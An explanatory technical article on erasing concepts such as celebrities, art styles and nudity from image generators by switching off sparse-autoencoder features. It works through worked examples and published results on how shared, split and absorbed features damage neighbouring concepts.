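# Erasing a concept with a sparse autoencoder when it shares features with its neighbours

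## Sparse autoencoders and concept erasure

Concept erasure removes a chosen concept from a trained generative model without retraining the model from scratch. In image generators, the concept is usually a named person, an artist's style, a kind of object, or nudity. In language models, it is more often a body of hazardous knowledge, such as what the WMDP benchmark covers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a short list of active features. If some of those features belong to the unwanted concept, switching them off should remove it.

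Concept erasure is needed because of what image generators learn from their training data. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in most of the experiments below, learned from more than 2.3 billion English image-text pairs, and Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that its makers left the known inappropriate material in. The model can therefore draw real politicians, imitate artists who never agreed to it, and produce nudes when the user did not ask for any. Retraining on cleaned data costs too much at that scale. Filtering the finished images costs little, but whoever runs the model can turn the filter off.

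Erasure has to remove the target concept, even when a prompt uses a synonym for it, and leave everything else intact. The hardest concepts to preserve are the target's neighbours, which are close to it in meaning, such as other celebrities when the target is one celebrity, or clothed people when the target is nudity. Methods that fine-tune the model's weights damage neighbours too. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found in *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) that with ESD, a widely used method of this kind, 92.15% of images no longer showed the erased object, but only 55.78% of images of other objects were still recognisable. SAEs were attractive because they leave the weights alone and offer a list of separate features to edit.

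### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each layer, a neural network's state is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, so a single coordinate of $x$ means little on its own. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an attempt to undo this overlap. An SAE learns a dictionary of $n$ directions, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and reconstructs each $x$ from a few of them.

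The recipe that the image-model papers follow comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on GPT-4. The encoder computes one activation per dictionary entry:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix and $b$ a learned offset. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets all the others to zero. The decoder then turns the surviving activations back into a vector of the original size:

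$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i$$

Each column $f_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and its activation $z_i$ is how strongly the feature fires on this input. The rebuilt vector is the offset plus a sum of at most $k$ terms, each a feature's activation times its direction. Concept erasure relies on this form because deleting one term leaves the others unchanged.

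Training minimises the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Older SAEs used a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, and added a penalty on the total activation to keep the number of active features small. That penalty also shrank every activation towards zero, and its weight needed tuning. TopK sets the number of active features directly. A second training term reduces the number of dead features, which are dictionary entries that stop firing on any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without countermeasures, but only 7% died with them in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million entries.

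An SAE is trained without labels, so it produces only a numbered list of directions. To find which of them fire for "Bill Clinton", one has to run prompts through the model and check. A feature is specific if it fires for the target and nothing else in the comparison, and shared if it also fires for a neighbour.

The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The difference, $r = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and an error that looks small can have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common and more forgiving measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the layer's activations to zero.

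### Where it goes in an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in small steps.

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, at most 77 in Stable Diffusion) and passes them through a stack of transformer blocks. It outputs one vector per token.
2. The sampler draws an array of pure random noise, a compressed stand-in for the picture.
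3. A denoising network, called the U-Net, takes the noisy array and the token vectors and predicts the noise. The sampler subtracts part of that prediction and repeats, typically 50 times.
4. A final decoder turns the cleaned array into pixels.

The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each image position has a query, each prompt token has a key and a value, and the match between query and key determines how much of the token's value the position receives. At every step, the sampler runs the U-Net both with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which makes the image match the prompt more closely.

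Researchers have put SAEs in two places along this route. The first is the text encoder. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, train an SAE on the output of its eighth block, with $n = 2^{19}$ (about 524,000) features and $k = 64$, treating each token's vector as one example. They argue that the text embedding carries most of the picture's meaning, whereas even a small change inside the U-Net is applied again at every denoising step and can have unexpected effects. Training for celebrities and styles took 56 minutes on one H100 GPU, and the SAE adds only 0.22% to the time Stable Diffusion v1.4 takes to generate an image.

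The other place to train an SAE is the denoising network. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) chose where by disabling the cross-attention blocks one at a time and checking how the images changed. Disabling one block degraded the objects most, and disabling another almost removed the style, so they trained an SAE on each, with $n = 20{,}480$ and $k = 32$. Each training example is the vector at one of $16 \times 16$ image positions at one denoising step. This takes more compute, with about 28 and 59 hours of training on a smaller GPU and roughly 10% extra time per image. In return, the features can be located in the image. Those for the *Bricks* style fire on the brick-like patches of the background, and those for *Butterfly* fire on the insect, whatever the style.

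### Encode, change, decode

The procedure is the same in both places, and in language models. Someone first picks a set $S$ of features to act on and a multiplier $m$. Then, for every vector that passes the chosen layer:

1. encode $x$ into activations $z$;
2. replace $z_i$ by $m z_i$ for each feature in $S$ and leave the rest as they are;
3. decode the changed activations into a vector;
4. hand that vector to the next layer in place of $x$.

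A multiplier of 1 leaves the feature unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative number reverses its direction.

What happens to the reconstruction error is a design choice with real consequences. Cywiński and Deja add it back after decoding. That matters for them, since their two SAEs leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. With the error restored, the output simplifies to

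$$x' = x + (m-1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i f_i$$

so if no feature in $S$ fires, the vector passes through untouched. Under this version a neighbour can only suffer through features it shares with the target, and naive deactivation, which switches off every feature that fires strongly for the target, puts those shared features into $S$.

Tian and colleagues pass on the decoded vector without adding back the reconstruction error, so every prompt that goes through the SAE loses some information, even if it is unrelated to the target concept. To limit this loss, they add a gate, a test that decides whether to alter an input. Their gate compares the reconstruction error with a threshold and passes on the original vector if it detects no target concept.

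The papers use notation inconsistently. For example, $\tau$ can mean a multiplier, a gate threshold or a percentile cut-off. From here on, we use the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Letters in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $\hat{x}$, $r$ | activation vector, its reconstruction, the error $x - \hat{x}$ | $\mathbf{e}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ for the first two in Tian and colleagues |
| $z_i$ | activation of feature $i$ | $s^\rho$ or $z^\rho$ in Tian and colleagues; $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in Cywiński and Deja |
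| $f_i$ | direction of feature $i$ | $\mathbf{d}_i$ in Cywiński and Deja |
| $n$, $k$ | size of the dictionary, number of active features | $d_{\text{hid}}$ and $K$ in Tian and colleagues |
| $S$ | features chosen for erasure | $F_{\text{erase}}$; $\mathcal{F}_c$ |
| $m$ | multiplier | $\tau$, and $\lambda$ in the appendix, in Tian and colleagues; $\gamma_c$ times the feature's mean activation on the target in Cywiński and Deja |
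| $\theta$ | threshold of the gate | $\tau$ in Tian and colleagues |
| $q$ | cut-off a feature's score must pass to enter $S$ | $\tau_c$ in Cywiński and Deja |

### How researchers measure erasure

UnlearnCanvas is the benchmark with the clearest definitions. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of 20 kinds of object, had a commercial service redraw each one in 60 artistic styles, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the result. The tests use 50 of the styles. Because every image has both a style label and an object label, a classifier can check the two separately, and on images from the fine-tuned model it names the style correctly 98.8% of the time. Three scores follow:

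- **Erasure accuracy** (UA in the papers) is the share of images from target prompts that the classifier does not assign to the target, whatever they show instead.
- **Retention accuracy within the target's kind** (IRA) is the share of other prompts of the same kind that still give the right result. If the target is the Van Gogh style, this covers the other styles.
- **Retention accuracy across kinds** (CRA) covers the other label. For Van Gogh, it asks whether dogs and horses are still recognisable as dogs and horses.

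The published figures average over all the targets, so the mean can be high even if a few neighbours are badly damaged. A harder variant tests the neighbour problem more directly. It erases a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh style, and separately scores cats in Van Gogh style, dogs in other styles, and unrelated prompts. In this variant, ESD kept 84.38% of the unrelated prompts, but only 4.88% of those with the same style and 14.72% of those with the same object.

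The usual test for nudity counts the exposed body parts that a detector called NudeNet finds in images generated from the I2P prompts. Schramowski and colleagues collected these 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion. Sexual content is only one of the seven categories they cover, which range from hate to illegal activity, and no prompt is certain to produce an inappropriate image. NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score. Most papers, including *SHIFT* (2026), count all detections above 0.6, and a lower count means better erasure.

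These totals can be safely compared only within a single table. For the same unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections, the body-part counts in Tian and colleagues add up to 743 (their printed total of 73 is evidently a slip), and those in *Selective Amnesia* (2023) add up to 809. One image can contribute several detections. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 381 of the 743, so the total is a loose proxy for what most people would call explicit. Other papers change the counting rule. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) sets the threshold at 0.45 or 0.6 to match the earlier work it compares against, and *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) reports the share of images flagged at 0.50.

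For named people, Tian and colleagues use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier, and report how often its top prediction matches the person in the prompt. This accuracy should fall towards zero for erased celebrities and stay near the unedited model's level for the rest. The unedited model reaches 89.12% on the 100 celebrities they want to keep.

When no classifier exists, researchers can use two general scores. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a model that places pictures and text in one common space. It should drop for the target concept and stay the same for others. When Tian and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles, it fell from 29.72 to 19.88 on those styles and did not change on 100 others. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images by the statistics of their visual features, and a lower score means the sets are more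 alike. It tracks general image quality when the comparison set is real photographs, commonly those paired with 30,000 captions from the COCO dataset. For neighbours, it is more useful to compare with the unedited model's own pictures, because FID then tracks how much the erasure changed. The related Kernel Inception Distance (KID) also compares sets of images, and is more reliable when there are few of them.

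## What happens to neighbours when all of a target's features are switched off

Naive deactivation is the simplest way to erase a concept with an SAE, but Tian and colleagues advise against it because targets and ordinary concepts often share features. Erasing "nudity", for example, would also remove information about the human body needed for "person". They present this overlap only as a hypothesis for why neighbours are damaged. The damage to the activation vector, though, follows directly from the decoder's arithmetic. How much of it reaches the image is still an open question.

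### What the neighbour loses

For a neighbour's vector $x$, rearranging the formula for an edit that restores the reconstruction error gives what the neighbour loses:

$$x - x' = (1-m)\sum_{i \in S} z_i f_i$$

The target determines which features are in $S$, but the activations in this sum are the neighbour's. The loss grows with those activations, so scaling a shared feature that barely fires for the neighbour does little harm, and if no feature in $S$ fires for the neighbour, even an extreme multiplier changes nothing. The factor $(1-m)$ is 1 for a multiplier of 0, 2 for −1 and 3 for −2. A negative multiplier therefore increases the harm to neighbours in the same proportion as the effect on the target.

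If the directions have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), the size of the loss is easy to compute:

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 = (1-m)^2\sum_{i \in S} z_i^2$$

Both formulas describe a single vector, but generating one image involves many. In the text encoder, each token has its own vector. "Bill Clinton" is two tokens, and Tian and colleagues merge their features into one list by taking each feature's highest activation across the tokens. The edit then applies that list to every token of a prompt, so a "man" feature collected from "Clinton" is also switched off at the word "man" in a prompt about somebody else. In the denoising network, the loss occurs at every image position and every denoising step.

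Cywiński and Deja's method limits the effect on neighbours somewhat. It changes a feature only where that feature's activation is above its average across target and other images combined, which drops the weakest terms from the sum.

### A constructed example

The activations below are hypothetical, and the five directions have length 1 and are orthogonal. The example leaves out the decoder's offset and the reconstruction error.

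| Feature | "Bill Clinton" (target) | "bearded man" (neighbour) |
|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 3 |
| face | 2 | 2 |
| grey hair | 1 | 0 |
| beard | 0 | 1 |
| Clinton's identity | 4 | 0 |
| **Squared length** | **30** | **14** |

Naive deactivation puts all four of Clinton's features into $S$. A multiplier of 0 then removes the target completely. The neighbour keeps only its beard feature and loses "man" and "face", which account for $3^2 + 2^2 = 13$ of its squared length of 14.

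Zeroing only the identity feature leaves the neighbour unchanged. It removes 16/30 of the target's squared length, and the remaining features represent a man's face with grey hair, which does not identify anyone in particular.

If the multiplier is set to −1 for all four features, the bearded man's vector moves by $2\sqrt{13} \approx 7.2$, nearly twice its length of $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$. Its length stays the same, but "man" is now −3, "face" is −2 and "beard" is still 1, so it points mostly away from its original direction. The later layers may never have received a vector like this during training.

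### Losses in real image generators

Real dictionaries contain features like the "man" in this example. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features on four blocks of SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. One of its features ranks among the ten most important for cats, for dogs and for horses. It fires on the animal's body whatever the species or pose, and its average activation on the other concepts is 10 to 100 times lower. Lei and Yao infer from this shared feature that erasing "horse" through its top ten features also affects cats and dogs, but they do not measure the effect.

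Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured losses of this kind in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. They propose a different way to train the SAE and use Cywiński and Deja's method as their baseline. That method is more selective than naive deactivation because it ranks features by how much more they fire for the target than for other concepts. It also applies a negative multiplier, so the losses reflect both the choice of features and the strength of the edit.

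The baseline did badly when the neighbours were very close to the target. When the target was Golden Retrievers, erasure accuracy was 75.0%, and retention accuracy on 13 other dog breeds was only 33.1%. When the targets were combinations such as dogs in Cartoon style, retention was 16.98% for other objects in the same style and 75.84% for the same object in other styles. Retention fell to 71.90% even for prompts that shared neither style nor object. Because the method restores the reconstruction error, some of the chosen features must have fired for concepts with nothing obvious in common with the target.

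The losses also accumulate as the number of targets grows, because each new target adds features to $S$. Kim and colleagues erased five kinds of object one after another and averaged the two retention scores after each erasure.

| Objects erased so far | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 97.91% |
| + bears | 93.27% |
| + birds | 87.32% |
| + butterflies | 18.40% |
| + cats | 4.96% |

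The sudden fall at the butterflies request suggests that it added a widely shared feature or a very strong multiplier, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. Over the same requests, erasure accuracy for architecture rose from 33.33% to 100%, although all the later targets were animals. A generator that can no longer draw anything recognisable would also score 100% on this measure.

### Interference between directions

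Switching off the target's features can also harm a neighbour that shares none of them. This could not happen in the constructed example, where all the directions were orthogonal. The directions in a real dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, because a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions and an SAE has many more features than that.

Suppose a vector contains Clinton's identity feature with activation 4 and a beard feature with activation 1, and the inner product of their directions is 0.3. (The inner product of two unit directions is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are identical.) A later layer that detects beards by projecting the vector onto the beard direction gets $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$. Zeroing the identity feature lowers this to 1. Multiplying the identity activation by −1 instead lowers it to $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so the projection no longer indicates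 a beard, even though the beard feature is not in $S$. In general, changing the activation of feature $j$ by $\delta$ changes the projection onto $f_k$ by $\delta\langle f_j, f_k\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product.

This spillover can happen only when the target and the neighbour appear together, as in "Bill Clinton beside a bearded man", where attention in the text encoder mixes earlier words into the vectors of later ones. If the neighbour appears alone and none of the target's features fire, $\delta$ is zero and nothing spills over. If the directions are so close that the target's feature also fires on the neighbour, it is a shared feature.

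Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, study this effect in language models. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the output that an isolated edit should produce and the output that the model gives. Part of the bound is there before any edit. The part that comes from editing feature $j$ is proportional to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \langle f_k, f_j \rangle^2$$

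Changing the multiplier from 0 to −1 doubles $\delta$, which quadruples this term. The result is an upper bound on the spill-over, derived for a simplified model with a linear read-out, and the actual spill-over may never reach it.

Miller and colleagues cite a known lower bound on the overlap between features in any dictionary of unit directions. For Tian and colleagues' SAE, which has about 524,000 features in 768 dimensions, the bound implies a root-mean-square inner product of at least 0.036 between different features. An overlap of that size is negligible for a single pair, but it is an average, and the features of related concepts may lie much closer together.

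Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap makes edits cleaner. They fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with a penalty on inner products between the SAE's directions, then adapted the model around the SAE. In 30 maths word problems, they switched off the feature for one man's name and inserted the feature for another, trying every pair of 12 names. The new name appeared correctly in about 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty, while accuracy on the maths did not change significantly.

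These figures show that the intended edit worked more often, but they don't directly show that other concepts suffered less. A more direct measure, the overlap between the edited and unedited answers, rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strictest penalty and fell under the two milder ones. So the evidence that orthogonality protects neighbours is fairly weak.

Experiments on image generators don't isolate the effect of shared features any better. Kim and colleagues' training reduces both the number of features that concepts share and the similarity between the concepts' directions, so either change could explain the improvement they report.

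### From the vector to the image

The length of the lost part is a poor guide to how much the picture changes. Lei and Yao trace an edit from the layer where it happens to the final image. For a small edit, the change in the U-Net's noise prediction is approximately

$$\Delta\epsilon \approx J\,(x' - x)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of how sensitive the prediction is to each number in the edited vector. If the later layers hardly respond to a direction, removing it has little effect. Another loss of the same length can ruin the image if it lies along a direction to which they are sensitive.

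For larger edits, even this approximation becomes inaccurate. Cross-attention, for instance, uses an exponential function to turn the match score between an image position and a token into a weight. If a token's score falls by 2, its weight relative to the other tokens drops to about 14% of what it was, and if the score falls by 4, to about 2%. When the sampler amplifies the prompt's influence, it also amplifies any error, and each denoising step starts from the altered result of the previous one.

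Experiments on language models confirm that the damage depends on more than the size of the change in activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, changed activations by the same amount along feature directions and along random directions. In all three models they tested, only the changes along feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks.

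They also found that suppressing three features at once could do far more damage than suppressing any one of them. With all three suppressed, the model produced placeholder text on unrelated control tasks, while each edit alone, at the same strength, left those tasks intact. The three directions were nearly orthogonal, so overlap between them is unlikely to explain the damage. This is a serious problem for naive deactivation, which switches off many features together, because testing the features one at a time can make them all look harmless.

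The model's response to an edit can also have a threshold. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares features that have many close neighbours in the dictionary with isolated ones. Pushing along a feature with many neighbours also strengthens the directions around it. If those directions favour the same behaviour, here refusing a request, the model starts to refuse at a much lower steering strength than it does with an isolated feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the effect of an edit varied with the prompt and sometimes ran opposite to the intended direction. Switching off the same shared feature may therefore do serious damage to one neighbouring concept but little to another.

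### Complete erasure against retention

Leaving the shared features on protects the neighbours, but whatever remains of the target may still suggest it. In the constructed example, with a multiplier of 0, the options look like this:

| Features switched off | Removed from "Bill Clinton" | Removed from "bearded man" |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 16/30 (53%) | 0/14 |
| identity, grey hair | 17/30 (57%) | 0/14 |
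| identity, grey hair, face | 21/30 (70%) | 4/14 (29%) |
| all four | 30/30 (100%) | 13/14 (93%) |

Switching off "grey hair" does no harm here only because the bearded man has none. If the comparison had included "elderly woman", "grey hair" would have been a shared feature too.

Whether it matters what remains after erasure depends on the concept. For a celebrity, a generic person is a good result. When Tian and colleagues erased Adam Driver from "An oil painting of Adam Driver" at layers 6 to 10 of the text encoder, the model still painted a person, but not him. For nudity, a human body without the specific features is much closer to what the erasure should prevent. Tian and colleagues found a multiplier of −2 sufficient for celebrities and artists' styles, but used −4 for nudity. At −4, any shared feature left in $S$ by mistake does five times the harm it would do at 0, and strong multipliers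 can also leave visible artefacts.

A compromise is to treat sharing as a matter of degree. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) finds that many features fire for several concepts, with activation ranges that partly overlap. It proposes suppressing a feature strongly when its activation is in a range that only the target produces, and weakly when other concepts produce it too. This can help if a feature fires at 8 for the target and at 2 for its neighbours, but not with "man" in the example, which fires at 3 for both.

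A poor choice of features can also suppress the neighbour without erasing the target. Kim and colleagues used the baseline method to erase "naked man" while keeping "naked woman". Detections of exposed female breasts and genitalia fell from 340 to 242, while the corresponding male detections went from 14 to 15. The male counts are too small to show a real increase, but the edit clearly did not erase the target.

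### Lost, distorted or replaced

Damage to a neighbour can take three forms, and each needs a different check. In the first, the neighbour is lost, meaning the generator can no longer draw it recognisably. This happened to most other objects by the fifth request in the sequential experiment.

A distorted neighbour is still recognisable but has changed in colour, shape or detail. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the truck disappeared, but its green leaked into the background where it had stood. Retention accuracy can miss this kind of damage, because a classifier may still name the scene or object correctly. Comparing the pictures with the unedited model's is more likely to reveal it.

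In the third case, the generator draws a different concept. Lei and Yao's examples are again of erased targets, where suppressing a horse or a motorcycle could produce a person, often with the original shape or position. Their explanation is that a diffusion model's early steps fix the rough layout, and once the features that made it a horse are gone, the later steps fill that layout with a nearby concept. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues erased artists' styles at layers 6 to 10, the model produced photographs of people, although the original pictures contained no people.

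Retention accuracy counts an image as a failure whether it shows the wrong breed or no dog at all, so the 33.1% for other dog breeds does not show which error the generator made.

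## Why related concepts end up with the same features

Some overlap between concepts would exist even in a perfect dictionary. Bill Clinton is a man, so a feature for "man" should fire for him. Other overlap comes from the SAE's training, which can merge two attributes into one feature, or make a feature that seems to represent a single person also encode part of a general attribute. A clean "man" feature can be left out of $S$, the set of features to switch off, but if one feature encodes both maleness and Clinton's identity, no choice of features will separate them.

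The feature for animal bodies that Lei and Yao found in SDXL seems to reflect a real similarity between the concepts, since cats, dogs and horses have similar bodies. Their method edits higher-ranking features more strongly, so how much erasing "horse" suppresses this feature depends on its rank. With the method's usual setting for objects, the average multiplier works out at −9 for the top feature and 0 for the tenth, before a cap on the total change is applied.

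Some of the overlap already exists in the original model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* finds that some of the model's neurons fire similarly for several concepts while others distinguish between them, and that the SAE's features show the same mixture.

### What the training objective rewards

Standard SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It has no term for keeping concepts apart, which Kim and colleagues give as the reason correlated attributes tend to share features.

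When dictionary entries are scarce, a sparse autoencoder can reduce its error more by learning features that related concepts share than by learning a separate feature for each concept. Suppose the training data contain 100 male politicians, and the model represents each one as a "man" direction plus an identity direction. Giving each politician his own complete feature takes 100 entries, none of which helps to reconstruct a man outside this group. A single "man" feature takes one entry and reduces the error for every man in the data.

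The limit on active features favours merging related concepts into one feature. If the dictionary has a feature for Clinton anyway, representing him as "man" plus "Clinton" uses two of the $k$ active features. Combining both in the direction of a single feature would use only one.

Sharing can also save active features when several related concepts appear together. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. In their model, each fruit is a common direction $v$ plus a part of its own, $\alpha r_i$. All these directions have length 1 and are orthogonal, and $\alpha$ determines how much the fruits differ. The SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, plus the squared reconstruction error. For a vector containing $c$ fruits, the costs are:

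- one feature per fruit: $\lambda c$, with no error;
- the common direction alone: $\lambda + \alpha^2 c$.

The common direction is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, this threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.33 for four. For one fruit, using the common direction is never better, because it saves no features and loses the detail. This limits how much the formula can explain about erasure, because the target is often the only concept of its kind in the prompt.

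The evidence for the formula is mixed. The formula located the switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings, but that check compared the same two quantities as the formula, so it provides little evidence about what happens in training. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on simulated data, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families (16 members), the SAEs kept the common direction alongside specific ones.

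They then studied families of nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. One such family has "fruit" as the parent and "apple", "banana" and "pear" as the children. For each family, they measured how much more closely the SAE's directions matched the parent than the children. The lower a family's threshold, the larger this difference should be. On families held out for the final test, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce it.

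For this recent preprint, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues originally preregistered a different measure, which failed with a correlation of +0.41 when the plan required −0.6 or lower. They chose the replacement afterwards but fixed it before scoring the final families. They also controlled for family size, which leaves $\alpha$ as the main source of variation in the threshold. The result therefore means roughly that families whose members differ less share more of their representation, which simpler theories would also predict.

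### Feature splitting

Feature splitting spreads one concept over several features, typically when the dictionary grows. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* with a spelling task, where the concept is a token's first letter. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L". The researchers counted a split when adding a feature to a simple classifier raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. Splits were more frequent in SAEs with fewer active features.

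A split like this need not harm neighbours, but it makes erasure harder, because any piece the search misses stays active. Similar splits seem to occur in image generators. In *SAEmnesia* (2025), the top feature for "Architectures" or "Rabbits" in an ordinary SAE fires on only part of the object, and does so inconsistently across denoising steps. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that "Church" and "Parachute" involve more features, and more scattered ones, than "Nudity" or "Van Gogh", and that "Parachute" was relatively hard to erase.

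Adding features doesn't always solve this. When Lei and Yao raised the number of features per block from 10 to 50 for five artistic styles, the styles generally weakened but did not disappear completely. Each added feature also increases the chance of selecting one that a neighbouring concept depends on.

The list of a target's features also varies with the random seed. Lei and Yao compared the top-ten lists for the same concept across different seeds. The average overlap, as a share of all features on either list, was 0.525, or about seven of the ten features in common. For this reason, they average over several seeds.

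### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction, and the general feature stops firing on inputs where the specific one fires.

Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that detects tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fails to fire on "short", but a feature for the word "short" does fire, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". That component is only about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

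Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the test, switching the feature off had no significant effect on the spelling task. The general "starts with S" information had evidently moved into the feature for the word "short".

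#### The toy model

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built data from four known components, each a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space and orthogonal to the others. Component 0 appeared in 25% of the examples, and components 1, 2 and 3 each appeared in 5%. They trained an SAE with four features on 100 million examples.

When the components occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then changed one thing. Component 1 could now occur only together with component 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", but still in 5% of all examples. The result was absorption:

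| SAE feature | When it fires | What its direction contains |
|---|---|---|
| general | component 0 present, component 1 absent | component 0 |
| specific | component 1 present | components 0 and 1 |
| the other two | component 2 or 3 present | component 2 or 3 |

Their proof shows why training prefers this. Let $\delta$ be the share of the general direction that the specific feature has taken over, from 0 to 1. When both components are present, the general feature fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction stays perfect, because the specific feature supplies the missing part. With the toy model's probabilities, the average total activation of the two features is

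$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20$$

which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Since the reconstruction error is zero either way, the penalty on activation decides the matter. The proof allows the specific feature's direction to grow longer. If every direction must have length 1, that feature has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ and the total falls only to about 0.27, but absorption still wins.

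TopK SAEs, which most of the image-model papers use, have no such penalty. Absorption still helps them because it frees one of the $k$ active features for something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy model with 12 components and a variant of TopK.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of component 0 varied, the general feature still fired if both components were present, but at 0.22 instead of 1. In another version, component 1 occurred without component 0 in 5% of its appearances, and the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present. So frequent co-occurrence is enough to weaken the general feature, even without a strict hierarchy.

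#### Absorption without a hierarchy

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Real cases may not all look like the toy model, though. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, again on first letters. About half of the tokens that activated these features did not start with the letter in question. If absorption always involved a specific concept inside a general one, all of them would have.

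In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 test tokens, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on "stasis" but also on "RestController". Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that absorption can be a plain overlap between two concepts, where the SAE uses the more specific one for the cases that overlap. For erasure, this means an absorbing feature may also be shared with concepts that nobody thought to compare.

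### What absorption means for erasure

In the earlier constructed example, "Bill Clinton" had a "man" activation of 3 and an identity activation of 4, and the squared length of his vector was 30. If the identity feature fully absorbs "man", its direction becomes 0.8 of identity plus 0.6 of "man", and it fires at 5, because $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ and $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. His original vector is unchanged, but editing the identity feature now changes the "man" component too.

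| | Separate features | "man" absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the "man" feature for Clinton | 3 | 0 |
| Activation of the Clinton feature | 4 | 5 |
| Squared length removed by a multiplier of 0 | 16/30 (53%) | 25/30 (83%) |
| Amount of "man" left at a multiplier of 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Amount of "man" left at a multiplier of −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Change to "bearded man" on its own | none | none |

The Clinton feature looks specific in both columns because it never fires for the bearded man. With absorption, however, switching it off removes maleness along with the identity, so the generic man who should remain in Clinton's place may disappear too. A negative multiplier reverses "man" even though the "man" feature is not in $S$. Checking which features fire for a retain set, the list of concepts to protect, would not reveal this.

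By the harm formula, this effect does not harm neighbours that appear alone. Absorption can even protect them, since a "man" feature that doesn't fire for Clinton will not end up in $S$ because of him. The effect does damage the rest of the target's own picture and neighbours that share a vector with the target, as in "Bill Clinton beside a bearded man".

If the target is the general concept, absorption causes the opposite problem. If a feature for poodles has absorbed the "dog" direction, switching off the "dog" feature leaves the concept of a dog in place when the input is about poodles. The erasure is then incomplete, and it is hard to predict where.

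All this follows from the arithmetic, but no published work appears to have measured absorption during concept erasure. The closest is Chanin and colleagues' test with the word "short", which confirms that switching off a specific feature can remove general information, though only for spelling in a language model.

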